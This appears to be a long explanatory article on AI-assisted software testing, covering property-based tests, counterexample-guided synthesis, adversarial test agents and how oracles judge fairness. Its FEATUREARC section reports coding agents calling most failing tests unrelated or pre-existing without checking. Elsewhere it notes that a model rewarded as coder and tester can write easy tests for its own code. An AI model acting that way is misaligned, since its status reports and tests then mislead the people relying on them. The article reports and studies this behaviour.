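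The stronger property still isn't a full specification. A program could treat 2029 as a leap year instead of 2028, repeat that swap in every 400-year cycle, and still have 97 leap years per cycle. The invariant from the table, that only multiples of 4 can be leap years, would catch this program, even though the lookup table and the near miss both satisfy that invariant. Together, the invariant and the count allow 161,700 behaviours, one for each choice of three non-leap years among the 100 multiples of 4 in a cycle. The four known cases reduce that to 4,656. Also requiring every multiple of 4 that isn't a century year to be a leap year would leave only the correct behaviour.

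### Properties written by language models

Finding good properties takes work, so researchers have tried using language models to find them. An early attempt, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), had models write tests from the documentation of 40 Python functions. Even with the best model and prompt, only about 41% of the tests ran without error and passed on the existing code.

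In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave the task of property-based testing to an agent that could read code, run its tests and revise them. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and looked for properties supported by the documentation or by how other code used a function. It examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. The experiment measured bugs found in existing software and did not compare the agent with another testing method.

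Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They considered 32% worth reporting to the software's maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that an AI grader had scored highest, so the rate for all 984 may be lower. The paper's estimate of $9.93 per valid bug applies the 56% to every report, so it is also somewhat optimistic.

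One of the valid bugs was in a function that splits a dictionary, a collection of labelled values, into chunks. The agent tested whether putting the chunks back together restored the original dictionary. It didn't, because the function returned the first chunk over and over. A test with a dictionary small enough to fit in one chunk could easily have missed this.

The agent also tested whether a function for calculating Easter always returned a Sunday. It did not. The maintainers agreed that this was confusing but said it was intended, because one of the function's options used a different calendar. The property was reasonable, but it was not part of the specification.

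Wrong properties are still common with newer models. Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5, alongside a simpler tool that writes tests from documentation and never runs them. They sampled 30 test failures from each. Nine of the agent's (30%) and four of the simpler tool's (13%) revealed real problems. The others came from incorrect expectations, including some about behaviour the documentation left open. The samples are too small to establish that the agent was more accurate.

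The researchers sampled only tests that failed, so those percentages don't measure the share of all properties that were wrong. A property that never fails may be correct and useful, or too weak to catch anything. In the separate sample of 500 tests, 1.5% mainly checked that the program did not crash. That figure gives some idea of how often the agent wrote trivial tests, but it doesn't include weak properties like the 400-year repeat.

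Careful review can remove most of the false alarms. Naziri and colleagues ran a larger search for bugs in which an AI agent filtered the failures, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Maintainers confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected only three, with the rest still awaiting a decision. Sixty-five of the confirmed bugs were new. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so a test that only checked whether the program kept running would have missed them.

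Software can also repair some wrong properties. *PropGen* (2026) describes a system that writes properties for mobile apps. The system tried to repair 127 properties that had caused false alarms and fixed 118 of them. In five of the nine failures, it changed the wrong part of the property. In the other four, the repaired property no longer tested what the original was meant to test.

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues used model-written properties to check code generated by other models. Among programs that passed their unit tests on two benchmarks, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property test. On one of the benchmarks, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed held-out tests still failed. These figures measure failures in finished programs, and some failures may reflect mistaken properties. When the researchers checked by hand, however, 26% of the failures exposed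 real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

### Using properties to repair generated code

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*) tested whether properties help a model fix bugs. Unlike the bug-finding experiments, it measured the correctness of the final code on hidden tests.

1. One model writes a program from a description and a few visible tests.
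2. A second model, the Tester, proposes five properties and writes code to check them. The system discards any check that contradicts a visible test.
3. A model generates 64 varied inputs, and the system runs the program on them with the checks in place.
4. If a check fails, the Tester selects the failing input with the fewest tokens, the small pieces into which models divide text. It sends the first model that input, the program's output and the broken property.
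5. The first model revises the program, and the process repeats up to five times.

This method selects a short failing input from those it already has, whereas Hypothesis searches for a simpler one.

The team compared the method with the same models' first attempts and with other repair methods, which also had up to five tries. The table gives results for two older models on two sets of programming-contest problems.

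| Benchmark and model | First attempt | Best other repair method | With properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 38.1% | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeContests, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

Most of the improvement over the first attempt did not depend on properties. For DeepSeek on LiveCodeBench, the best other method gained 9.2 points and the property method gained 12.1. Across these four comparisons, the property method gained about 3 to 6 points more than the best other method.

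A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating what the property contributes. The researchers took programs that had failed a visible test and gave the model one chance to fix each. In one condition, the model received the input, expected output and actual output. In the other, it received a description of the same failure as a violation of a general rule. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the share of correct programs rose from 28.1% to 32.0% with the ordinary feedback and to 36.2% with the rule. By explaining what was wrong with the answer, the rule may help a model avoid patching only a single case, which was the developer's mistake with 1900.

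Simpler failing inputs also helped. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, choosing the shortest failing input improved the average score by 13.2 points over the first attempt, compared with 9.1 for the longest. On the short exercises of MBPP, the gains were nearly the same, at 7.6 points for the shortest and 7.2 for the longest.

When the researchers added property checks to first-attempt programs, silent wrong answers fell from 25.3% of outcomes to 12.6%, because the checks turned them into visible failures. About half of the wrong answers therefore satisfied every property. Comparing each check with the visible tests can remove false properties, but not weak ones such as the 400-year repeat.

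He and colleagues also measured how much better the feedback could have been, using HumanEval exercises on which the older model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had initially failed the hidden tests. The model fixed 23.1% of these programs with feedback from ordinary test-based repair, 53.8% with feedback from properties, and 76.9% with feedback from the hidden tests themselves. With only about 39 exercises, each program counts for more than two percentage points. The last figure is a generous upper limit, because the model revised its code using the same tests that judged the result.

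## How does a second agent write tests meant to break a program?

A programmer who misunderstands a task can easily repeat the misunderstanding in the tests. Someone who thinks 1900 is the only multiple of 4 that isn't a leap year will write a program that treats 2100 as a leap year, add a test that 2100 is a leap year, and see it pass. A second person or AI model working from the specification may not share the mistake.

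AI agents' own tests are a poor guide too. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents to build 73 software features in stages. At each stage, the agent received a written specification, extended its own earlier code and ran any tests it chose. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour, but the agent never learned the result.

In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of those that ended with a failing test. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, passed the hidden tests almost as often when its last test run failed (68.1% of stages) as when it passed (68.6%). The agents' tests were least informative when the previous stage had failed. Of the stages that followed a failure and ended with the agent's tests passing, 24.5% passed the hidden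 tests.

Testing every stated requirement did not ensure that the code was correct. In 239 stages with no earlier failure to build on, the agent tested every requirement and its tests passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. For a sample of 60, the researchers identified the first expectation the code failed to meet. The specification stated 34 of these expectations outright and implied another 12, and the remaining 14 followed from the code the agent had started with. A second reader would have had the information needed to write the missing tests.

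Agents also tended to dismiss test failures. Of the 367 stages where the last test run failed, agents called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321, but in only 23 of those had they run the same test on the starting code to check. These results are a reason to try a separate tester, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show how much one would help.

### The attacker loop

An attacker is an agent or process that writes tests meant to break a program. Its work fits into a loop:

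```text
1. program = propose(specification, suite)
2. while the attacker has budget left:
3.     input = search_for_breaking_input(specification, program)
4.     if the specification does not cover input: go back to 2
5.     answer = oracle(input)
6.     if program(input) matches answer: go back to 2
7.     add the test (input, answer) to the suite
8.     program = revise(program, suite)
9. return program and suite
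```

Every search uses up part of the budget, whether or not it succeeds. Lines 4 and 5 protect correct programs from unfair tests. Line 7 hardens the suite, and line 8 changes the program. Many systems leave out line 8 because they are built only to improve the suite. Others, such as AdverMCTS, use the attacker's tests to choose among candidate programs.

Here are two rounds on the leap-year function, starting with the near miss and the four known cases. The attacker might first try the year 0, which line 4 rejects because it is outside the specified range.

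| Program | Years it gets wrong | Test the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` | 74 | 2100 is false |
| `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year == 2000)` | 24 | 2400 is true |
| the reference solution | 0 | none |

After the first round, the programmer concludes that century years are not leap years but keeps 2000 as an exception, because a visible test requires it. The second round shows that 2000 is not the only exception, and the programmer finds the 400-year rule.

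A programmer who only added each failing year to a list of exceptions would need 74 rounds, one for each year that the near miss gets wrong. The attacker does equally well in both cases, and the difference in rounds comes entirely from how the programmer revises.

### When the attacker is a solver

This loop is older than coding agents. MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* traces it to a 2006 paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and four colleagues. Their method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), began with a "sketch", a program with some parts left blank by the programmer for software to fill in.

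Course notes from the University of Washington describe CEGIS as two alternating steps. The synthesis step finds a program that is right on every input collected so far. The verification step looks for a counterexample, an input on which that program is wrong, and adds any it finds to the collection.

CEGIS differs from other methods in that its verification step can end in a proof. Let σ(P, x) mean that program P meets the specification on input x. The goal is a program for which σ(P, x) holds for every x. As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains, the verifier gives a logic solver the negation, ¬σ(P, x), and asks for an x that makes it true. Any x the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, P meets the specification on every input and the loop ends.

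Suppose the programmer remembers that the leap-year rule has a final exception but not which number it uses:

```python
def sketch(year):
    return (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % HOLE == 0
```

Suppose also that the synthesis step always picks the smallest whole number that fits.

1. The smallest number that fits the four known cases is 8. The verifier finds a counterexample, because the program treats 200 as a leap year.
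2. With "200 is false" added, the smallest number that fits is 16. The verifier finds no counterexample, so the loop ends.

The program is correct, although the number 16 looks like a mistake. A year divisible by both 16 and 100 is also divisible by 400, and every other multiple of 16 is already a leap year under the first half of the rule. A reviewer comparing the code with the calendar might have rejected it.

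The sketch also prevents the kind of patching that would take 74 rounds, because no number in the blank can turn the program into a list of stored answers. But the sketch may be too restrictive. If the synthesis step finds no number that fits, no correct program has the form the programmer chose.

### What a language model cannot guarantee

A language model can take over either step, and each replacement gives up a different guarantee.

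If a model searches for failing tests, finding none no longer proves that the program is correct. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that CEGIS can run with a verifier that finds counterexamples but cannot certify correctness. The loop still works, but when it stops, the program has only passed the tests that were tried.

How likely a surviving program is to be correct depends on the attacker. Suppose half of all programs are wrong, and the attacker breaks 65% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Out of 200 programs, 100 correct and 35 wrong ones survive, so about 26% of the survivors are wrong. This attacker is roughly as good as the best one in the CodeHacker experiments described below.

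When a language model writes the program, old mistakes can return. A conventional synthesiser considers only programs that agree with every counterexample so far. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system for writing access-control rules, points out that this can't be assumed of a language model. A model that revises its code to handle 2400 might get 1900 wrong again. Running the whole suite after every revision catches this, which is one reason to keep each breaking test permanently.

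*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) proposes storing each counterexample's test with the rule that a repair must preserve and a known bad repair that the checks must reject. For the year 2100, the rule would be that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The bad repair would be the program with a second exception for 2100. Rejecting that program takes at least one more test, such as "2200 is false", so these records make it harder to pass the tests by patching a single case.

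Language models don't offer these guarantees, but they can work from prose and on ordinary software, whereas a solver needs a formal specification and a program it can analyse. Some tasks allow the two to be combined. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), models inferred regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, while a conventional verifier supplied counterexamples. The counterexamples substantially improved the results, especially when they came in clusters.

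### What the attacker may see

An attacker can work from the specification alone or with extra information, and each kind of information helps it find the near miss's mistake in a different way.

| The attacker sees | How it might break the near miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the specification | Reads the rule about century years and tries one | Has to guess where the code is likely to fail |
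| A reference solution | Runs both programs on many years and looks for a disagreement | Repeats any error in the reference |
| The candidate's code | Notices `year != 1900` and tries other century years | May accept the code's assumptions, or write tests that break only this program |
| Surviving mutants | Learns that no test catches `% 200` in place of `% 400`, and tries 2200 | Finds only gaps that resemble the mutants |

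An attacker can have several of these at once, and a reference solution often only supplies the answers. Seeing less sometimes helps, because an attacker that has never seen the code cannot inherit its mistakes. Some audits of programming-contest test suites hide from the attacker the programs it is meant to catch. During training, a model rewarded as both coder and tester can earn reward by writing easy tests for its own code, so Code-A1 trains two separate models with opposing goals.

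### Aiming at surviving mutants

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp, has used surviving mutants to direct a test generator called ACH. The user gives it a concern, such as privacy, and it looks for bugs of that kind that the existing tests would miss. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads part of an app, its tests and an example of an earlier privacy bug, and writes a version containing a similar bug.
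2. The system keeps this mutant if it compiles and passes all the existing tests.
3. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, and the system discards it if so.
4. The model sees both versions and writes tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. The system runs the tests, keeps those that behave as intended every time, and sends them to engineers for review.

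The team ran ACH on 10,795 classes from Meta's Android apps. It generated 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests. The model judged that 4,660 of these behaved differently from the original code, and the system produced 571 new tests. Of those tests, 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them.

Meta's earlier tool, TestGen-LLM, aims at coverage. It produced tests for 32% of the classes but killed only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH produced tests for 5.3% of the classes and killed 15% of the mutants. The comparison favours ACH, because ACH's tests were written to kill these mutants. Still, it shows that tests written for coverage miss most of these mutants.

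Equivalent mutants caused less trouble than usual because, as Harman and colleagues point out, a test that kills a mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, so engineers never have to look at one that is. Equivalent mutants still waste computing time, and the model alone recognised only 47% of them. Of the 381 mutants that the team checked by hand, 93 were equivalent because the model had added a comment announcing a bug without changing the code. Once the system stripped out added comments and discarded identical copies, it caught 96% of equivalent mutants, and 95% of those it discarded were equivalent.

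In December 2024, engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. The rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, which the team thinks may reflect the two groups' cultures. Of the tests they rated, reviewers judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy. They often accepted the others because those tests covered a tricky case or untested code. These figures don't measure how many real bugs the tests later caught. Since every test had to pass on the existing code, none could expose a bug that was already there.

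ACH does not adapt its mutants to the new tests. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdverTest, in which two agents take turns. The test agent reads a description of each surviving mutant, such as "`x + y` became `x - y`", and writes a test to kill it. The mutant agent then writes new one-line bugs in code that no test runs or where earlier mutants survived. The test agent always moves last, so it has a chance to respond to every mutant before the suite is final.

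An example from JFreeChart, a chart-drawing library, shows why the mutants help. One of its functions fails when the left-hand block of a layout is wider than the space available. The test agent's first suite and four other tools missed this bug. Two of the mutant agent's 70 mutants removed or reversed a safeguard against negative widths. In trying to kill them, the test agent found the unusual layout that exposes the bug. Since the safeguard was apparently part of the bug's fix, the agents seem to have started from the corrected code. If so, they were guarding against a known kind of bug, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

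The researchers tested AdverTest on 200 real Java bugs and compared the share it detected with the shares detected by HITS, the best competing method based on language models, and EvoSuite, a conventional test generator.

| Underlying model | AdverTest | HITS | EvoSuite (no model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.63% | 61.38% | 40.80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.05% | 33.93% | 40.80% |

The paper's reported 8.56% improvement over HITS is relative. With DeepSeek, the absolute difference is about five percentage points. On another 47 bugs, published after DeepSeek's training data ended, AdverTest found 31 and HITS found 29.

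The measure counts a bug as detected if any test fails on the faulty version, even if that test also fails on the fixed version. A test with a wrong expected answer would therefore count as a success. Some of AdverTest's lead could come from such false alarms, although the competing methods could have benefited from them too.

### Aiming at one program

On the programming-contest site Codeforces, contestants can "hack" one another's solutions by submitting an input that makes an accepted program fail. CodeHacker automates this. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, count a hack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

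- The input obeys the problem's constraints.
- The reference solution handles the input correctly.
- The target program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or uses too much time or memory.

The second agent, a language model, writes only the test input. The reference solution computes the expected output, so a correct program can't fail because the model got the arithmetic wrong.

CodeHacker reads the target program's code and then experiments on it. For example, to check whether the program mishandles networks with disconnected parts, it runs the program on a network of two isolated points. It can also calculate how many steps the program would need in the worst case, or whether an intermediate value would grow too large for the computer to store. When an attack needs a large input, CodeHacker writes a small program to generate it, since a model could not type out a network with 100,000 points.

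Some of CodeHacker's attacks depend on details that can't be guessed from the specification. For example, some programs compare long strings by reducing each one to a single number, called a hash. If the code shows how the program computes the hash, CodeHacker can construct two different strings with the same hash, and the program will treat them as identical. Only about 0.4% of submissions were open to this attack, but it worked on all of those.

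The targets were incorrect programs that had passed a weaker set of tests. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of them, GPT-5-Mini 51.40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.65%. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.76% when it answered without reasoning at length first. Newer models may do better, but a failure by any of these three to break a program was weak evidence that the program was correct.

The researchers also tested the system on GPT-5-Mini with parts removed one at a time. Removing the ability to revise failed attacks lowered the success rate from 51.40% to 46.60%. Removing the component that analyses the target's code lowered it only to 49.86%. This second drop is smaller than the design would suggest, but it doesn't show how much seeing the code helps, because the remaining components may still have had access to it.

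Adding the successful hacks to an existing collection of contest tests raised the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected from about 85% to 96%. The share of correct programs they accepted stayed at about 96%. But CodeHacker targeted wrong programs from the same collection, so these figures may overstate how well the tests would catch new wrong programs.

### How much do further rounds add?

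Using a second agent costs more than asking one model once for a good test suite. Chang and colleagues compared versions of AdverTest on 50 bugs, using GPT-OSS-120B. A single round of tests detected 27% of the bugs. Further rounds raised this to 40% when the test agent knew that some mutants had survived but not which ones, and to 54% when it was told what the mutants were. In this small sample, the extra attempts and the details of the mutants contributed about equally to the improvement.

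Otterson studied the same question in two experiments, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. A Tester model writes a suite for a Python module, and a Critic model then writes tests to kill the surviving mutants. The Critic stops after four rounds, or sooner if two rounds in a row kill nothing new. A new test counts only if it passes twice on the unaltered module. Only the test results determine whether a mutant is killed, so no model judges another's work.

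In the first experiment, the Tester and the Critic were both Claude Sonnet 5. Across four modules, the loop killed 105 mutants that a single round missed, and missed none that the single round killed. However, each condition began with a newly written suite, and the quality of first suites varied widely. On one module, five attempts by the same Tester killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. Some of the loop's advantage could have come from starting with a better suite by chance.

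A review of the draft paper by another AI model found this flaw, and the second experiment removed it. The Tester wrote five suites for each of the four modules. Otterson froze each suite and ran every version of the loop from that same starting point. Let S be the set of mutants that survive the frozen suite, and let Δ be the number of them that the Critic's tests kill. The result for each suite is the incremental kill rate:

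ρ = Δ / |S|

| Module | Mean share of survivors killed |
|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% |
| packaging | 77% |
| rag-guard | 87% |
| idna | 99% |
| Average | 78% |

The 95% interval for the average is wide, from 0.592 to 0.935, because the modules differ greatly and there are only four of them, two of which Otterson wrote. The Critic can add tests but not remove any, so Δ cannot be negative. The experiment could therefore measure only the size of the gain, which was large on these modules.

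The comparison is with stopping after the first suite, so it does not show that a separate Critic beats giving the Tester the same list of survivors. The Critic was the same model as the Tester, with a new task and precise information about the gaps.

### Does the critic need to be a different model?

Two copies of one model may miss the same bugs, so a critic from another company might find more. Otterson tested this by replacing Claude Sonnet 5 as the Critic with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs about the same per token.

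In the first analysis, GPT seemed to be the better Critic. It killed 217 mutants that Claude missed, and Claude killed none that GPT missed. If the two Critics were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all n disagreements favoring the same Critic would be 2 × (1/2)^n. For 217 disagreements, that is about 9.5 × 10^−66.

Almost all of this difference came from a fault in the experiment. The software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens without reporting it. Claude wrote much longer replies than GPT, so it repeatedly hit the limit, and the system rejected the incomplete test files and recorded no kills for those rounds. Automatic checks missed the problem because nothing crashed. It was discovered during a review of the finished analysis, when the reviewer asked why those rounds kept failing.

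On the packaging module, Claude's disadvantage of 32 mutants disappeared when Otterson raised the limit and ran it again. The module that accounted for the other 185 froze repeatedly during the reruns, so Otterson left it out. On a third module, graph-guard, GPT now killed five more mutants than Claude. The probability of five disagreements all going in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold set in advance. Both Critics killed nearly every mutant in the other three modules, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

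The second experiment, a pilot, repeated the comparison from the frozen suites. GPT's kill rate was higher than Claude's by an average of 0.178, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.347. GPT cost $2.01 in total and Claude cost $11.14, about 5.5 times as much, mostly because Claude produced 678,564 tokens and GPT produced 100,545.

A single run accounts for 59% of the additional mutants that GPT killed. In that run, the system rejected Claude's first reply for a formatting error, and the second reached the new limit of 32,000 tokens. Claude scored zero, while GPT killed 39 of the 40 surviving mutants. Without this run, GPT's average advantage falls to 0.129, and under a stricter calculation the interval begins at 0.004, barely above zero.

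The results for graph-guard are better evidence of a difference in ability. Claude killed exactly five of the ten survivors in each of the five runs, including three in which the system accepted every reply. The mutants it missed involved small numerical tolerances. GPT killed all ten in four runs and seven in the other. Claude could be prone to overlook this kind of error both as Tester and as Critic, or GPT could be better at this kind of problem. Telling these explanations apart would require also running the comparison with GPT as the Tester, and using several models from each company.

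In the pilot, GPT looked like the better choice of the two Critics because it was cheaper and had fewer rejected replies. The pilot is weak evidence that a critic should generally come from a different company. Both experiments also measured only mutants killed, which is an indirect measure of how well a suite finds real faults. Neither experiment directly tested whether a critic leads to better programs, because the loop had no step in which a programmer revised the code.

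## How do we know that a breaking test is fair?

A bad test can easily break a correct program. If an attacker earns a reward for every failure, the incorrect test "2100 is true" earns the same reward as the correct test "2100 is false", because each breaks some program. The test therefore has to be checked as well as the program.

A test t is fair if every correct program passes it, meaning S lies inside A({t}). Nobody can run every correct program, so testers look for the three mistakes that make a test unfair: a wrong expected output, an illegal input, and a requirement that isn't in the specification.

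### Three kinds of unfair test

The test "2100 is true" has a wrong expected output, so the reference solution fails it and the near miss passes it. With this test added, the suite would reject the correct program and keep the wrong one, and a programmer who changed the reference to pass it would introduce a bug.

Year 0 is an illegal input because the specification covers only the years 1 to 10,000. Suppose the attacker runs the reference on year 0 anyway. The reference returns true, because 0 is divisible by 400, and the attacker records true as the expected answer. Another programmer's function might return false for any year below 1. It would fail this test despite being correct for every year the specification covers. Year −4 causes the same problem.

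A test with a legal input and the right expected answer can also be unfair if it requires something the specification doesn't. Suppose a test imports a helper function called `is_century` from the programmer's file before checking that the program returns false for 2100. A correct program without that helper fails at the import, before the test checks the year.

The most common mistake in a test depends on where the expected outputs come from. *Nexus* (2025) sorted the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, had written for several coding benchmarks. On six of them, wrong expected outputs accounted for 80% to 91% of the errors and invalid inputs for the rest. When a trusted program computes the expected outputs instead, most of the wrong outputs disappear, and invalid inputs become the main problem.

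### The oracle problem

Often nobody knows the right output for a new input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on this difficulty and related topics. It classifies oracles, which are ways to judge whether an output is correct, by the information they use. Specified oracles use a formal specification. Derived oracles use other evidence, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a second program. Implicit oracles detect only obvious faults such as crashes, so they need no knowledge of the task. If none of these is available, a person has to check the output.

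The survey also defines an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know "in all but the most trivial cases". Let G(a) mean that behaviour a is really correct, and D(a) that the oracle accepts it. Then:

- the oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so it never accepts wrong behaviour;
- the oracle is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so it never rejects correct behaviour.

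Fairness is completeness in this sense. The terms are easy to confuse, because Tretmans calls a test suite "sound" when no correct program fails it, which is closer to what Barr and colleagues call "complete".

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. The test "2100 is false" could rest on the written calendar rule, another program's output, or a language model's memory, and it would look the same in all three cases. In 42 of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle used no external specification. Only 11 studies reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour, while 38 reported oracles that were too weak. This difference may partly reflect what researchers look for, since Mughal and Bilal warn that how often a failure is reported may not match how often it happens.

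### Where the right answer comes from

| Oracle | How it could judge the year 2100 | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Run one trusted program | Repeats that program's bugs and answers illegal questions |
| Agreement | Run several separately written programs and take the majority answer | The programmers may share a mistake |
| Brute force | List the multiples of 4, cross out the multiples of 100, and restore the multiples of 400 | Too slow for large inputs, and its author may misread the task |
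| Property | Check that the years 2000 to 2399 include exactly 97 leap years | The property may be false or too weak |
| Model as judge | Ask a language model | The model may be wrong without any sign of it |

**A reference solution.** A single trusted program is the most convenient oracle, and it can badly mislead researchers. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured by how much. Two small language models wrote tests for programming-contest problems, and the researchers tried to improve the tests by altering their inputs:

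1. The model wrote up to three tests for a problem, and software added six altered inputs.
2. One accepted solution supplied the expected outputs.
3. The researchers selected up to three tests that broke many known wrong programs, and measured how many other wrong programs those tests broke.
4. They then ran the remaining accepted solutions on the selected inputs, and deleted every test on which any of them crashed, timed out or disagreed.

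Before step 4, the altered inputs seemed to raise the share of wrong programs caught by 10.58 to 13.38 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of problems. After step 4, the change was between −1.47 and +2.18 points. In one case, an apparent gain of 11.58 points shrank to 2.12, so 9.46 points came from trusting a single reference. Adding one more accepted solution was enough to reduce the apparent gains to between 3.60 and 4.32 points.

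Two doctoral students then examined a sample of 300 inputs from the deleted tests, without knowing how any program had behaved on them. When the sample was weighted to represent all such inputs, the share that both students judged invalid was 94.41%. The reference had produced outputs for inputs that the problem didn't allow, and other programs "failed" because their outputs were different.

But both students judged 3.60% of the inputs valid, so disagreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. The figure was 27.91% among inputs that the model wrote in extra independent attempts rather than by altering existing ones. That estimate comes from only 50 inputs, but it suggests deleting every disputed test may remove some of the more interesting ones.

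The program under test is the worst choice of reference. A tester who runs the near miss on 2100 and records its answer gets the test "2100 is true". *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

**Agreement among independent solutions.** Suppose three programs each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular year, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is

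3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With eight programs, the chance that five or more are wrong is about 0.0004, assuming their errors are independent. If every programmer has forgotten the century rule, all eight programs will give the same wrong answer about 2100. Mughal and Bilal therefore treat separately developed programs as stronger evidence than several programs written by the same model.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of models sharing errors. For 1,795 test inputs on recent contest problems, the researchers compared the answer from accepted human solutions with the votes of programs written by language models. In 15 cases, a wrong answer got more votes than the human answer. Brute force confirmed the human answer in 13 of these, all on one problem. The other two inputs were too large for brute force, so the researchers relied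 on weaker arguments.

**Brute force.** Property tests can compare code against a brute-force program, which is slow but simple because it tries every possibility. It rarely shares a clever algorithm's bugs, so it is a good way to settle disagreements between other programs. It works only on inputs small enough for it to finish, and it doesn't help if its author misunderstood the problem.

Testing a property of the output is most useful for fairness when a task has several right answers. If the task is to return any leap year after 2020, a test that expects 2024 is unfair to a program that returns 2028. A fair test would check only that the answer is a leap year after 2020. The property still has to follow from the specification, unlike the rule that Easter is always a Sunday.

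Some systems, including AdverMCTS, use a model as the judge. Mughal and Bilal point out that the term "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it. A model that compares an output with the written calendar rule can cite that rule, while one that answers from memory has nothing to cite.

The contest experiment shows that a set of plausible tests can contain mostly wrong answers when a model writes the expected outputs unaided. On the problems from outside the development set, Liang and colleagues looked only at inputs for which three accepted solutions agreed on the output. One model's expected output matched the agreed output 27.79% of the time, and the other's matched 50.12% of the time. These models had only 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the larger one ran without extended reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of the error rate of a leading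 model today.

### Checking the input

A reference solution will usually return something for an illegal input, so a separate program has to check legality. Testers call it an input validator. For the leap-year function it is one line:

```python
def is_legal(year):
    return type(year) is int and 1 <= year <= 10_000
```

A validator can be too loose or too strict. One that checked only `year >= 1` would admit the year 20,000 and let an attacker break correct programs with it. A validator that required `year >= 1000` would discard some fair tests and miss some bugs, but it would never cause a correct program to fail. When the specification is unclear, the stricter validator is safer for judging programs, though it makes the test suite weaker.

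Real validators often have to check more than a range. For example, a contest problem might require an order in which to do a set of tasks, and guarantee that no tasks depend on each other in a circle. An input with a circle has no valid answer, so a program's output on it doesn't show whether the program is correct. The validator therefore has to search the whole input for circles before accepting the test.

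### The AtCoder audit

AtCoder is a Japanese site that runs programming contests and marks entries with its own tests. Xie and colleagues used coding agents to look for wrong programs that those tests had accepted. They chose 106 problems and took the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave them 20,375 programs.

Five agents, built on models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. They saw only the problem statement and one accepted human solution, not AtCoder's tests or the programs they were trying to break, so they couldn't tailor a test to one program's quirks.

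A failure counted as a bug only if it survived several checks:

1. **Consensus.** Eight accepted human solutions ran on the input, and their majority answer became the expected output. One of the eight was the solution that the agent had seen, but it could not form a majority alone.
2. **Arbitration.** If a larger group of accepted programs disagreed with the eight, the researchers reconsidered the expected output. Brute-force programs settled disputes that voting could not.
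3. **Legality.** A validator checked the input against the problem's rules.

The researchers also repeated every failure on a single machine and discarded differences that came only from rounding. This is what happened to the failures found by Codex, OpenAI's agent:

| Stage | Accepted programs still under suspicion |
|---|---|
| Codex's tests found a logic error or crash, and AtCoder's did not | 746 |
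| Remove programs that AtCoder's tests had caught for running too slowly | 736 |
| Remove failures that did not recur reliably | 729 |
| Remove cases in which the eight solutions were the outliers | 604 |
| Remove rounding differences | 589 |

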